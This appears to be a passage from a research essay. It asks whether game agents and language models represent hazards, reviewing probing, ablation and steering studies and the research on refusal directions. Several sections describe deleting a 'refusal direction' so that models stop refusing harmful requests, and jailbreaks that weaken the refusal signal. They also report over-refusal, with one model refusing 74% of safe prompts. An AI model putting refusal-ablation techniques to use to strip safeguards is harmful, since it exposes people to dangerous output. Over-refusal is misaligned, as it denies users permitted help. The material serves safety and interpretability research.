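| Game and edit | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo: monkeys and coconuts removed | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Freeway: cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Pong: opponent holds still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
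| Boxing: player turned red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues measured each change relative to a player that moves at random:

change = [(E − R_E) − (O − R_O)] / |O − R_O|

O and E are the player's scores in the original and edited games, and R_O and R_E are a random player's scores in the same versions. A random player scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong, so the PPO agent's change is (5.6 − 38.6) / 38.6, or about −85%. The human players improved by about 55%, but they were still poor at Pong and scored only three points more than the PPO agent in the edited game.

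Every kind of agent did worse on the variants overall, though not on every one. IMPALA held up best among the agents that play from the screen image, but it still lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 variants that people also played. Seeing objects in a simplified form helped with colour changes. In Boxing, one such agent fell from 94 points to 80 when its player turned red, while the ordinary PPO agent lost its entire score. The simplified form did not help much with most changes to how a game works.

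The human scores come from an online study. Each participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played one edited version for 15 minutes. The final data include 128 of the 160 people who finished, leaving out those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble. Average scores rose on 13 of the 15 variants. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the edit replaces two banks with police cars, and by about a third in Ms. Pac-Man, where the edit changes the maze.

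### Misled by a cue, or lost in a strange scene?

An agent may fail in an edited scene because it was following the wrong cue, or because the scene is unlike anything in its training. Simplified games with human controls only partly address this objection.

The human scores show that most of the edited games are not harder for people, but not that the games are familiar to a network. People know before they start that a parked car won't run them over. The Freeway instructions also stated that all the cars had stopped, and everyone played the edited version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice. Of these advantages, the agents had only practice. The study also has no human scores for the other 17 variants.

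Training an agent on the edited game from the start is a useful second control because it shows whether the game can be learned from the screen. In Delfosse and colleagues' HackAtari experiments, PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong averaged −12.6 against the lazy opponent, while agents trained against that opponent averaged 18.1. PPO agents can therefore learn to play the edited game well.

Kangaroo fails this control because PPO agents trained on the NoDanger variant itself also scored zero. In the normal game, agents earn most of their points by punching monkeys, so removing the monkeys removes most of the reward along with the danger. To score without them, the kangaroo has to climb a long way, which an agent that starts by moving at random rarely manages. When the kangaroo started on a random floor, sometimes closer to the joey, agents did learn to reach it. The drop from 13,525 points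 to zero is therefore poor evidence about whether the agent recognized danger, even though it looks like the most dramatic result in the table.

Freeway is more informative, because agents can learn to cross among stopped cars. The trained agents may have failed to do so for an innocent reason, since an agent that has learned to wait for a nearby car to pass may wait forever beside a parked one. HackAtari includes another variant with all the cars stopped, and the PPO agent scored 39 there, well above its 31 in normal traffic. IMPALA did the reverse, scoring 35 in the first variant and 11 in the second. Stopped cars were equally new to the agents in both variants, so novelty alone can't explain these scores, and where the cars stood probably mattered.

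Turning all the cars black is the edit most like recolouring the lava. The PPO agent's score fell from 31 to 25 and IMPALA's from 33 to 28, so most of their ability to cross did not depend on the cars' usual colours. DQN's score fell from 27 to 10. In the earlier experiments, PPO agents trained on single-coloured cars did as well as those trained on the normal game, and people did not find that version harder. The score counts crossings, and a car that hits the chicken only delays it, so a lower score could mean more collisions or more hesitation.

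A third control is to make another edit that should be just as strange but shouldn't affect the model if it relies on the suspected cue. Breakout provides a rough example. Turning all the bricks red left the PPO agent's score almost unchanged, at 413 compared with 391, but turning the ball and paddle red reduced it to 4. An agent that failed whenever the colours looked odd would have failed both times. This agent evidently depended on the look of the ball, the paddle or both, although the edit doesn't show which.

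The agent's behaviour after the edit is also evidence. The Amidar agent that stood still seems to have been lost, whereas an agent that follows a cue should do something specific and wrong. In Pong, an agent that follows its opponent should move its paddle to the height of the motionless opponent. A score of −15 shows only that the agent missed most of the balls. Recording the paddle's position at each miss would show how often the agent was still following its opponent.

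## Third view: look for the hazard inside the network

Researchers who use edited scenes or randomized levels can miss a cue that nobody thought to test, such as a dark edge around the lava. The third view is that they should look inside the network for whatever distinguishes lava from safe floor.

Suppose one number in a middle layer is high whenever lava lies ahead, whatever its colour or position, and low otherwise. If a researcher sets the number to zero, the agent walks into lava, and if the researcher raises it, the agent detours around bare floor. The researcher now has a partial explanation of how the agent avoids lava, and can predict its behaviour in an untried scene by checking whether the number rises. A list of passed tests gives much weaker grounds for such a prediction. This advantage matters most for language models, because nobody can write down every possible wording of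 a dangerous request.

The prediction could fail in a new scene, because the researcher has confirmed the link between the number and lava only in the scenes available so far. But it is quick to check, since a computer can calculate the number for thousands of scenes without playing any of them to the end. If the number rises at a harmless red rug, that is a warning even if the agent happens to cross the rug safely.

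A hazard concept has to track the hazard and guide avoidance. Probes provide evidence that the network tracks the hazard, but testing whether this guides avoidance requires changing the network's activations and observing what the agent does.

### What a probe measures

To build a probe for lava, a researcher collects several thousand game states, labels each one according to whether lava lies directly ahead, and records the activations of one layer. The activations for one state form a list of numbers, h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

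score = w · h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Training adjusts the probe's weights w and constant b until the score is above zero for most lava states and below zero for most others. The network's own weights stay fixed. For example, with three activations h = (2, 1, 0), weights w = (1, −0.5, 3) and b = −1, the score is 2 − 0.5 + 0 − 1 = 0.5, so the probe classifies the state as lava.

The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far a state lies along it. Researchers often skip the training and simply subtract one average from another, which Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, describe as the most common choice for steering:

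v = (average h with lava) − (average h without lava)

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain enough information to tell lava from floor, but not that the agent's moves depend on that information. The first layer of a network passes on most of the picture, so a probe there could probably detect lava along with many things that never affect a move, such as the colour of the sky.

### Checks on the probe

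The probe may also have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with random labels. Their probes identified each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random, and the word kept that label wherever it appeared. ELMo can't have learned these labels, because the researchers invented them afterwards. A probe can therefore do well only by working out which word it has been given and memorizing that word's label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

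selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes score equally well on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 units could have memorized nearly everything. The control also changes which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that it is easier to identify the word itself from the first layer. The layer where a probe is most accurate may therefore not be the best place to look for the property.

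A probe can rely on position, just as an agent can. If lava usually fills the middle cell in the recorded grids, a probe that detects only where the agent is standing will predict lava quite well. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a similar problem in language models. Its probes distinguish hidden states that lead to success from those that lead to failure, and some positions in the text have higher success rates than others. The control shuffles the true labels among the states at each position, so position stays as informative but nothing else in the state helps. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

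A probe can be highly selective, meaning that it does well on the real labels and badly on random ones, without detecting the hazard itself. If all the lava is red, a probe that detects red will be highly selective for lava. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the insides of AI systems, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property, which goes too far for hazards.

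Two other checks help with that problem. One is to train the same kind of classifier on the raw input, such as an image's pixels or a count of the words in a request. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the network represents anything beyond the surface cue. The other is to test the probe under conditions absent from its training data. A probe trained on grids with red lava should still detect lava when it is blue, and should not detect any when the tile ahead is red but harmless. In practice, probes for harmful requests often do much worse on new datasets.

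### Does the network use what the probe finds?

Deletion is one way to find out. The researcher removes the part of the activations that lies along the direction v, and lets the network continue from the result:

h′ = h − [(v · h) / (v · v)] v

After this step, every state scores zero along v. If the agent now walks into lava but still climbs, jumps and finds the goal, the direction probably mattered for avoiding lava in particular. If it gets worse at those other skills too, the deletion may just have damaged the network. Deleting a random direction of the same kind gives a baseline.

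If deleting a direction doesn't change the agent's behavior, the result is harder to interpret, because the same information may survive elsewhere in the network. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore argues that deleting a single direction doesn't test whether the information is necessary. A researcher can at least train a new probe on the edited activations. If that probe still detects lava, the agent may be detecting it too.

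Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much of what a probe detects affects a model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to answer deceptively when labeling factual statements true or false. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each of the model's hidden states as a sum of a few features from a stock of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each matched the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

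Deleting features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many the researchers deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the deletions didn't make it produce gibberish. The gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Even so, much of what the probe responded to had little effect on the answers.

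Where deletion removes v, steering adds a multiple of it:

h′ = h + αv

If v represents lava, a positive α should make the agent avoid bare floor. α has to be moderate, because a large enough push in almost any direction disrupts the network. Torop and colleagues found that some directions in three language models detected a concept well, yet adding them made the model's output show less of the concept. Correcting the sign for such directions improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments. Something similar could happen in a game agent if a number that rises near lava helps suppress avoidance. A probe could not distinguish that number from one that promotes avoidance.

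How the researcher fits the probe also matters. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that ordinary linear probes, fitted without a penalty on large weights, can decode a quantity accurately but fail when researchers use them to change it. This happened even in a small model for which the researchers had every possible example. The paper recommends choosing the size of the penalty by how well the resulting direction works in interventions.

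A third technique copies activations from one scene into another. The researcher prepares two grids that differ only in whether lava lies ahead, and runs the network on both. Then the researcher runs the floor grid again, replacing the activations at one layer with those recorded from the lava grid. If the agent now turns aside, the copied activations carried whatever makes it avoid lava. The researcher can narrow this down by copying only some directions and comparing the effects:

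share transferred = (effect of copying some directions) / (effect of copying everything)

Copied activations come from a real scene, so they are less likely than steered ones to put the network into a state it never normally reaches. But copying also transfers any unintended difference between the two scenes. If the lava is red and the floor is grey, the copy includes "red" along with "lava", and separating them requires a pair in which the lava and floor are the same colour.

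These methods can find something as complicated as a plan inside a game agent. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The researchers used probes to look for concepts useful for planning, then traced how plans formed inside the network. When they intervened on those plans, the agent's behavior changed.

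### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

The 2020 CoinRun experiment used deletion on a hazard. The researchers trained an agent for about two billion time steps and examined the third of its five convolutional layers. For each picture, they calculated how much each activation raised or lowered the agent's estimate of its chance of finishing the level, then grouped activations that tended to contribute together. One group responded to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left.

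They then permanently edited the network's weights. For a group with direction v, they changed the next layer so that the part of the activations along v no longer affected it, using the same projection as in the deletion formula. Each direction lay almost entirely in a single channel (one detector applied across the whole picture), so the edit nearly disconnected that channel. They made one agent blind to buzzsaws and another to left-moving enemies. For comparison, they also ran the unedited agent in a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws. Each test covered 10,000 levels, and the table shows the percentage of levels the agent failed, broken down by what it hit.

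| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore left-moving enemies | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The first edit made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and left other failures almost unchanged. General damage to the network would not have produced that pattern, so this is strong evidence that the agent used the feature to avoid buzzsaws. The second edit was slightly less precise. It also increased collisions with right-moving enemies, possibly because enemies can change direction during a level.

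The bottom row shows what happens when the agent can't see buzzsaws at all. Compared with that, the edit produced only partial blindness:

(12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) ≈ 39%

The researchers briefly tried repeating the edit, but could not get beyond about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. They concluded that the agent had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. So a researcher who has found one feature that controls avoidance can't assume that, in untried cases, avoidance will fail whenever that feature does.

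The experiment also doesn't show whether the feature responded to the hazard or just to its appearance, since simple visual shortcuts are enough to solve CoinRun. One false alarm suggests it responded to appearance. The buzzsaw feature activated on the agent's own character, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background. The estimated chance of success dropped from 94% to 85% for a single time step, but the agent's behaviour didn't change. Recolouring the saws and measuring the feature again would directly test whether it depends on appearance, combining the second view's method with the third's.

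### The refusal direction

In language models, researchers first found a direction for the avoidance itself. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identified one in chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and deleting it largely stops the model from refusing harmful ones.

Later work has qualified the claim that a single direction controls refusal. In a replication, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that deleting the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% but did not eliminate them. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) identified several directions that control refusal independently. It also showed that intervening on one direction can affect another even when the two are at right angles. *There Is More to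 Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 refusal directions and found that they produce different styles of refusal, including one that cites the model's inability to act.

A direction that controls refusal doesn't necessarily represent harm. In the lava grid, a feature that makes the agent turn aside might represent the lava or the turn. Deleting the feature would send the agent into the lava either way, so telling the two apart requires cases where one occurs without the other.

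### Harm and refusal at different points in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used cases of that kind in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Chat software adds formatting markers after the user's request to signal that the model should reply. The researchers noticed that models refused much less without these markers, which suggested that refusal might arise at the markers. They therefore compared hidden states at the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt.

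They began with harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted. At each of the two points, these formed two clusters. Then they took the model's mistakes, meaning harmful requests it had accepted and harmless ones it had refused, and measured which cluster each mistake was closer to. One of their measures compares cosine similarities, which are 1 for two lists of numbers pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles:

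s(h) = cos(h, centre of refused harmful) − cos(h, centre of accepted harmless)

A positive s means that the state lies closer to the harmful requests that the model refused.

| Request | At the end of the request, closer to | At the end of the prompt, closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but accepted | Harmful requests | Accepted requests |
| Harmless, but refused | Harmless requests | Refused requests |

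So the clusters followed harm at the end of the request, but at the end of the prompt they followed whether the model was about to refuse. The researchers also checked neighbouring tokens, but both kinds of mistake clustered by harm in every model only at the last token of the request. The design resembles the crossed tables of the second view, with refusal as the second factor. It separates harm from refusal but not from wording, so a surface cue that distinguishes the harmful requests from the harmless ones could still explain part of the clustering.

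Clustering is also only a form of decoding, and it allows another explanation. At the end of the prompt, the model might still be sorting requests by harm but misjudging some of them, which would also explain why it accepted harmful ones and refused harmless ones. To test this, Zhao and colleagues turned the clusters into directions. The harmfulness direction comes from the end of the request, and the refusal direction from the end of the prompt:

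v_harm = (average h, harmful) − (average h, harmless)

v_refusal = (average h, refused) − (average h, accepted)

In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. Adding either one still made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show what each direction represented.

The researchers needed a question that would get one answer if the model judged a request harmful and another if it refused. They described what a user wanted, asked "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a user who wants to make a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it as "No". For a user who wants to make a bomb, the model normally answers "Certainly". Either subtracting the harmfulness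 direction or adding the refusal direction changed this to "No".

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of a request, while the refusal direction mainly triggers words of refusal. They report that some methods of bypassing a model's safeguards weaken the refusal signal but leave much of the harm signal in place, and that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harm signal. A developer can therefore use the harm signal as a safety filter. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it performed about as well as, or better than, a separate model trained for that purpose. *HARC* (2026) instead fine-tunes models so that the two directions work together.

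When a model refuses a harmless request that its activations group with other harmless requests, it only partly meets the definition of a hazard concept. It correctly distinguishes the request from hazardous ones internally, but that distinction does not guide the refusal.

### Is answering "No" a refusal?

A reader of the researchers' forum post objected that answering "No" to the question about harm isn't refusing, because a model that refuses doesn't answer the question. If steering along the refusal direction produces "No", it has arguably failed to produce a refusal, and perhaps the direction doesn't control refusal.

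One of the researchers replied that the name "refusal direction" describes the direction's effect, which is to make the model produce whatever words express refusal in context. In the test, the model had been told to choose between "No" and "Certainly". The researcher expected that without that instruction, the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes answer something like "No". The researcher left open whether language models represent declining to answer as such, or whether refusal for them is just producing certain words.

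The reply is reasonable, but the objection exposes a weakness in the half of the test that uses harmless requests. There, "No" is both the correct answer and the word that the refusal direction promotes, so an unchanged "No" can't show that the model's judgement stayed the same. The bomb example is more informative, because the refusal direction produced "No" even though that answer means the request is harmless. The same direction seems unlikely to make a model refuse requests by making them look safe, so a push toward the word itself is the better explanation.

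Reversing the question would make the test stronger. If the researcher asks whether the request is safe, steering the model along the harmfulness direction should change its answer about the cake from "Certainly" to "No", because the answer should follow the model's judgement. Steering along the refusal direction should produce "No" to both questions.

### How far the result carries over

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the steering test on newer models. Adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of judgements in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But the Llama effect disappeared in a stricter test that compared the harmfulness direction with random directions, using pushes of the same size. In that test, the harmfulness direction reversed no answers and pushed them toward "safe". The Qwen result is evidence that the original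 finding wasn't limited to the models first tested. The Llama result shows how easily the effect of a strong push can be mistaken for an effect of the harmfulness direction itself.

Reblitz-Richardson also copied activations between matched requests in OLMo-3, an open seven-billion-parameter model, to find out what refusal depends on. Each successive copy included more of the directions that represent moral content, such as whether a story describes something wrong. Reblitz-Richardson then measured the changes in two internal signals, one for refusing a request and one for judging it morally. The table gives the share of the full effect that each copy transferred, pooled over 42 pairs of requests.

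| Moral directions copied | Moral judgement | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying more moral directions kept changing the judgement signal, but the refusal signal stopped changing after three. Copying the harm direction alone transferred 0.33 of the effect on refusal, more than all 16 moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 responds to harm but not to most of the other moral content in the network.

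A third of the effect is a lot for one direction to explain, but surface cues could account for some of the other two thirds. The sample was also too small to rule out that the difference between judgement and refusal was due to chance. In a related test, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most severe requests, so these internal signals are a poor guide to how often it would refuse.

The results were different in Llama-3.1-8B, where copying moral content transferred 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement. Copying only the harm direction transferred 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Two models can therefore refuse dangerous requests based on different internal information, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the other.

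Even one model may use more than one variable to represent harm. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies across risk categories, while the refusal direction is more consistent. In the lava example, the network would have several detectors, perhaps one for lava and one for pits, but one shared way of avoiding them. The researchers suggest this could help explain why fine-tuning a model to accept one kind of unsafe request sometimes weakens its safeguards against others, since such training may act on the shared refusal direction.

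*Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) also studied subtypes of harm separately and found that they had much in common. Steering along the main direction of the space they span almost eliminated harmful output and reduced the model's usefulness only slightly. The detectors may therefore overlap without being identical. The degree of overlap matters for untried cases, because a direction computed from requests about weapons may respond only weakly to a request about fraud.

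## Fourth view: only a new kind of hazard shows a concept

On the fourth view, a concept of hazard should extend to dangers that the system never met in training, so the most convincing evidence is success on a held-out hazard type. An agent might avoid lava in every position and colour, using a lava detector that researchers have located inside its network, and still walk into the first pit it meets. It has learned what lava is, but perhaps nothing about danger in general.

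Testing the agent on a pit has a large advantage over editing the lava, because a pit lacks every cue peculiar to lava, including those nobody has thought of. Editing the lava requires guessing which cue the agent follows. The pit test is also closer to what worries people about deployed systems, since designers can't test variations of a danger that nobody anticipated.

### How new is the new hazard?

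The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that the usual division of tests into familiar and out-of-distribution is too coarse, because tests differ in how far they are from training. The table gives four steps of increasing distance for an agent trained on red lava and a language model trained to refuse plain requests for bomb instructions.

| What is new | Game | Language |
|---|---|---|
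| Position | The lava fills a different cell | The request comes at the end of a long, harmless message |
| Appearance | The lava is blue but still bubbles | The request is worded as a scene for a novel |
| Mechanism of harm | A pit kills by a fall | The request is for a poison |
| Category of harm | A thief takes the agent's coins | The request is for help with pension fraud |

An agent that falls into the pit may still recognize lava of any colour, so failure at a high step doesn't show memorization at the lower ones. People fail at the high steps too. Someone who had never heard of radiation might pocket a radioactive pellet, but that wouldn't show that they had only memorized where fires occur. The fourth view is right about what a general concept of hazard requires, but a system can have a good concept of one hazard without having the general concept.

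### Leaving one type out

Suppose a game has four hazards: lava, pits, buzzsaws and gas. Researchers train an agent on levels with lava, pits and buzzsaws until it avoids all of them. They freeze its network and count how often it avoids gas on new levels. Then they train three more agents, leaving out a different hazard each time, because gas might be unusually easy or hard to avoid.

The count needs a scale. An agent trained with no hazards at all shows how often the gas is avoided by luck, and an agent trained on all four types shows how avoidable it is. If A is the percentage of gas clouds avoided, then

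transfer = (A_left out − A_no hazards) / (A_all types − A_no hazards)

With made-up figures of 50%, 20% and 95%, transfer is (50 − 20)/(95 − 20), or 0.4. The agent gets 40% of the benefit of training on gas without having seen any gas.

Near-duplicates between types can inflate this figure. If the gas glows red like the lava, an agent that avoids red will avoid the gas too. In language the overlap is harder to notice. Suppose a tester leaves out fraud and tests on 200 fraud requests, 60 of which ask for password-stealing software that closely resembles the malware requests in training. A model that refuses 95% of those 60 and 40% of the other 140 has an overall refusal rate of

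0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 40% = 56.5%

The figure for fraud that is really new is 40%. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a finding about malware carried over to privacy violations. They avoided overlap by removing requests that belonged to both categories, such as one for malware that steals personal data. Researchers who test probes take a similar precaution when they leave out a whole dataset.

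A hazard left out of refusal training, such as fraud, is seldom new to a language model. The model has read about fraud in its original training text, and if it is a finished chat model, its developers have probably already trained it to refuse some fraud. A tester therefore needs to measure the refusal rate before the new training as well. Starting from a model with no refusal training, as Kim and Kim did, would make a cleaner test.

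### When nothing marks the danger

Whatever rule an agent follows, it could avoid an unmarked pit only by luck. As with recoloured lava, the test is fair only if the agent can see the information it needs or has already learned it.

A designer could supply that information by having loose balls roll around the level. In training, the agent sees balls burn up in lava and break apart on buzzsaws. In the test, a ball rolls into a grey pit and doesn't come back. An agent can avoid the pit on first sight if it has learned to stay away from wherever things are destroyed, but not if it has only learned to avoid red and spinning things.

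The hazard itself destroys the ball, so a vanishing ball is evidence of harm rather than just another cue that accompanies the hazard. Until an agent has been harmed, it can only respond to evidence like this. The designer should still include places where balls disappear harmlessly, such as a chute that returns them later.

Language models usually already have the information needed to recognize a new kind of hazard. A model that can explain why pension fraud hurts people has enough information to refuse to help with it, even if every refusal in its training was about bombs. The fairness condition is therefore much easier to meet for language models than for game agents that learn only from rewards.

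### Avoiding lava because it is unfamiliar

A system can also avoid a new hazard without recognizing it as dangerous, by avoiding everything new. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) built a planner that does this. In their example, a designer writes a reward function for a robot that must reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map is 5% lava, which the designer forgot to mention.

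A robot that takes the written reward literally may drive through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and only for the kind of map the designer had in mind. The robot considers many possible reward functions, each a list of weights w on features such as "dirt" and "lava". It judges how probable each one is by

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ) / Z(w)

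Here φ counts the features the robot would meet on the training map if it followed the written reward. P(w) is the prior probability of the weights, β is the designer's assumed competence, and Z(w) corrects for reward functions that give every route a high reward. The training map has no lava, so the lava entry in φ is zero and the written reward gives no information about the weight on lava.

The robot then plans for the worst case. In the version that worked best, it scores each step of a route by the least favourable of a sample of plausible reward functions:

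score of a route = sum over its steps of min over w of [w · φ(step)]

Suppose the sampled functions all give dirt about 0.1, but their values for lava vary between −5, 0 and +5. The robot counts every lava cell as −5 and goes around the lava.

This planner entered lava less often than the literal one, even when it received each cell only as 50 numbers with no indicator for lava. Both planners did worse when the robot first had to classify each cell as dirt, grass or target, because it could mistake lava for the target.

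The robot would calculate the same −5 for a harmless blue carpet. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would also avoid a giant pot of gold. An engineer may want this caution, but it is not a hazard concept. To distinguish a hazard concept from caution about anything unfamiliar, a tester has to add unfamiliar harmless objects and count how often the system avoids those too. For a language model, the equivalent is a set of harmless requests that are as unlike its training data as the held-out harmful ones.

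### The yellow gem

A system may also carry its behaviour over to a new object because of a feature the tester didn't consider important. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. When they put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem). The agent seemed to have learned to seek yellow objects rather than lines.

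In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents on a simpler version to find out why. They first noticed that the original game shrank its picture before the agent saw it, which made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. So they redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends.

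Researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a maze. The agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, most preferred the gem. When the line was green, many preferred the line and others preferred the gem. An agent receives a picture as separate red, green and blue channels, and pure yellow is red plus green. An agent that had learned to spot the yellow line in the red channel could not detect a green line there, so it went for the gem. An agent that relied on the green channel could detect both the line and the gem.

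On a plain black background, about as many agents preferred a red line to a green one as the reverse. An agent's choice between those two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the gem to a red line. The apparent preference for colour over shape therefore depended largely on which channel the agent happened to have learned to use. Some behaviour was so rare that only a large sample could reveal it. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, just one capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

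Both experiments tested goals. Hazards may differ, because a trained agent reaches its goal in every successful episode but rarely touches a hazard. Still, the experiments suggest two ways to misread a test on new hazards. If the yellow line had been a hazard and the agent had avoided yellow gems 89% of the time, a tester could easily have reported that its avoidance extended to a new type of hazard. And an agent that detects red lava through the red channel might avoid yellow flowers and white tiles, which register in that channel too, and seem generally cautious.

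### Refusal trained on one kind of harm

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests about politics only, such as requests for propaganda or targeted manipulation. They generated about 40,000 of these requests, obtained refusals to them from the model itself, and fine-tuned it on the results. They then tested it on three broad collections of harmful requests and on the XSTest prompts that look alarming but are safe.

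| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful political requests refused | 9.47% | 84.75% |
| Unsafe answers to broader harmful requests | 26.26% | 0.14% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 2% | 74% |

The bottom row removes most of what would otherwise be very strong evidence in the middle row for a general concept of harm. A model that refuses three quarters of safe prompts will produce few unsafe answers whatever it has learned. López-Ávila and colleagues acknowledge that the gain in safety can't be separated from the rise in false refusals.

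The researchers did get the model to better distinguish benign from harmful requests about politics by adding pairs on the same topic that differed only in intent. On 1,539 new pairs, refusal of the benign requests fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusal of the harmful ones fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. This is good evidence that the model can learn to respond to intent instead of topic, though the researchers had not finished checking for near-duplicates between the training and test requests. The result also covers only the category the model was trained on, so it doesn't show how well the distinction carries over to fraud or weapons.

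Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, changed a small part of a model's weights to make it refuse one category of harm. They first located the parts of the network that most affected refusal in that category. They then fine-tuned two copies of the model on the same harmful requests, changing only those parts. One copy (θ⁺) learned to begin with a refusal and the other (θ⁻) to begin by complying. The difference between the copies, scaled by a strength α, went back into the original model θ₀:

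θ′ = θ₀ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

In Llama-3.1-8B, the edit for crime raised refusal on WildJailbreak, a broad set of disguised harmful requests, from 32% to 83.8%. Refusal of harmless prompts rose only from 1.2% to 2.6%, so the edit did not make the model refuse everything. But WildJailbreak includes requests about crimes, so it only partly tests the edit on new categories.

A test across categories in Gemma-3-4B is stricter. The unedited model refused 63.9% of crime requests, while the model edited for crime refused 92.8% and the model edited for health refused 93.9%. The health edit worked as well on crime as the crime edit did, even though it was made without any crime requests. In the main test, however, the model edited for health refused only 52.2% of health requests, and it also refused 9.6% of harmless prompts. That would make sense if the edit mostly made the model more likely to refuse in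 general, and crime requests were already close to the threshold for refusal.

This explanation also fits the finding that, inside such models, the directions for harm vary by category more than the direction for refusal does. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that refusal directions vary mainly with the reason a model gives for refusing, not the topic of the request. The effects of training on one category could therefore spread to others through a shared way of refusing, even if the model doesn't recognize what the harms have in common.

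*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compares training a model to answer harmful requests with one fixed refusal and training it to answer them with one fixed, unrelated sentence. Within about 100 training steps, both models reproduced their sentence almost perfectly on the training requests and on new harmful ones. The unrelated sentence serves as a control for bare refusals, because its spread to new requests does not show that the model understood why they were harmful. The model might still have used a distinction between harmful and harmless requests to decide when to produce the sentence, but only tests on harmless requests could show whether it did.

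### Do reasons carry further than refusals?

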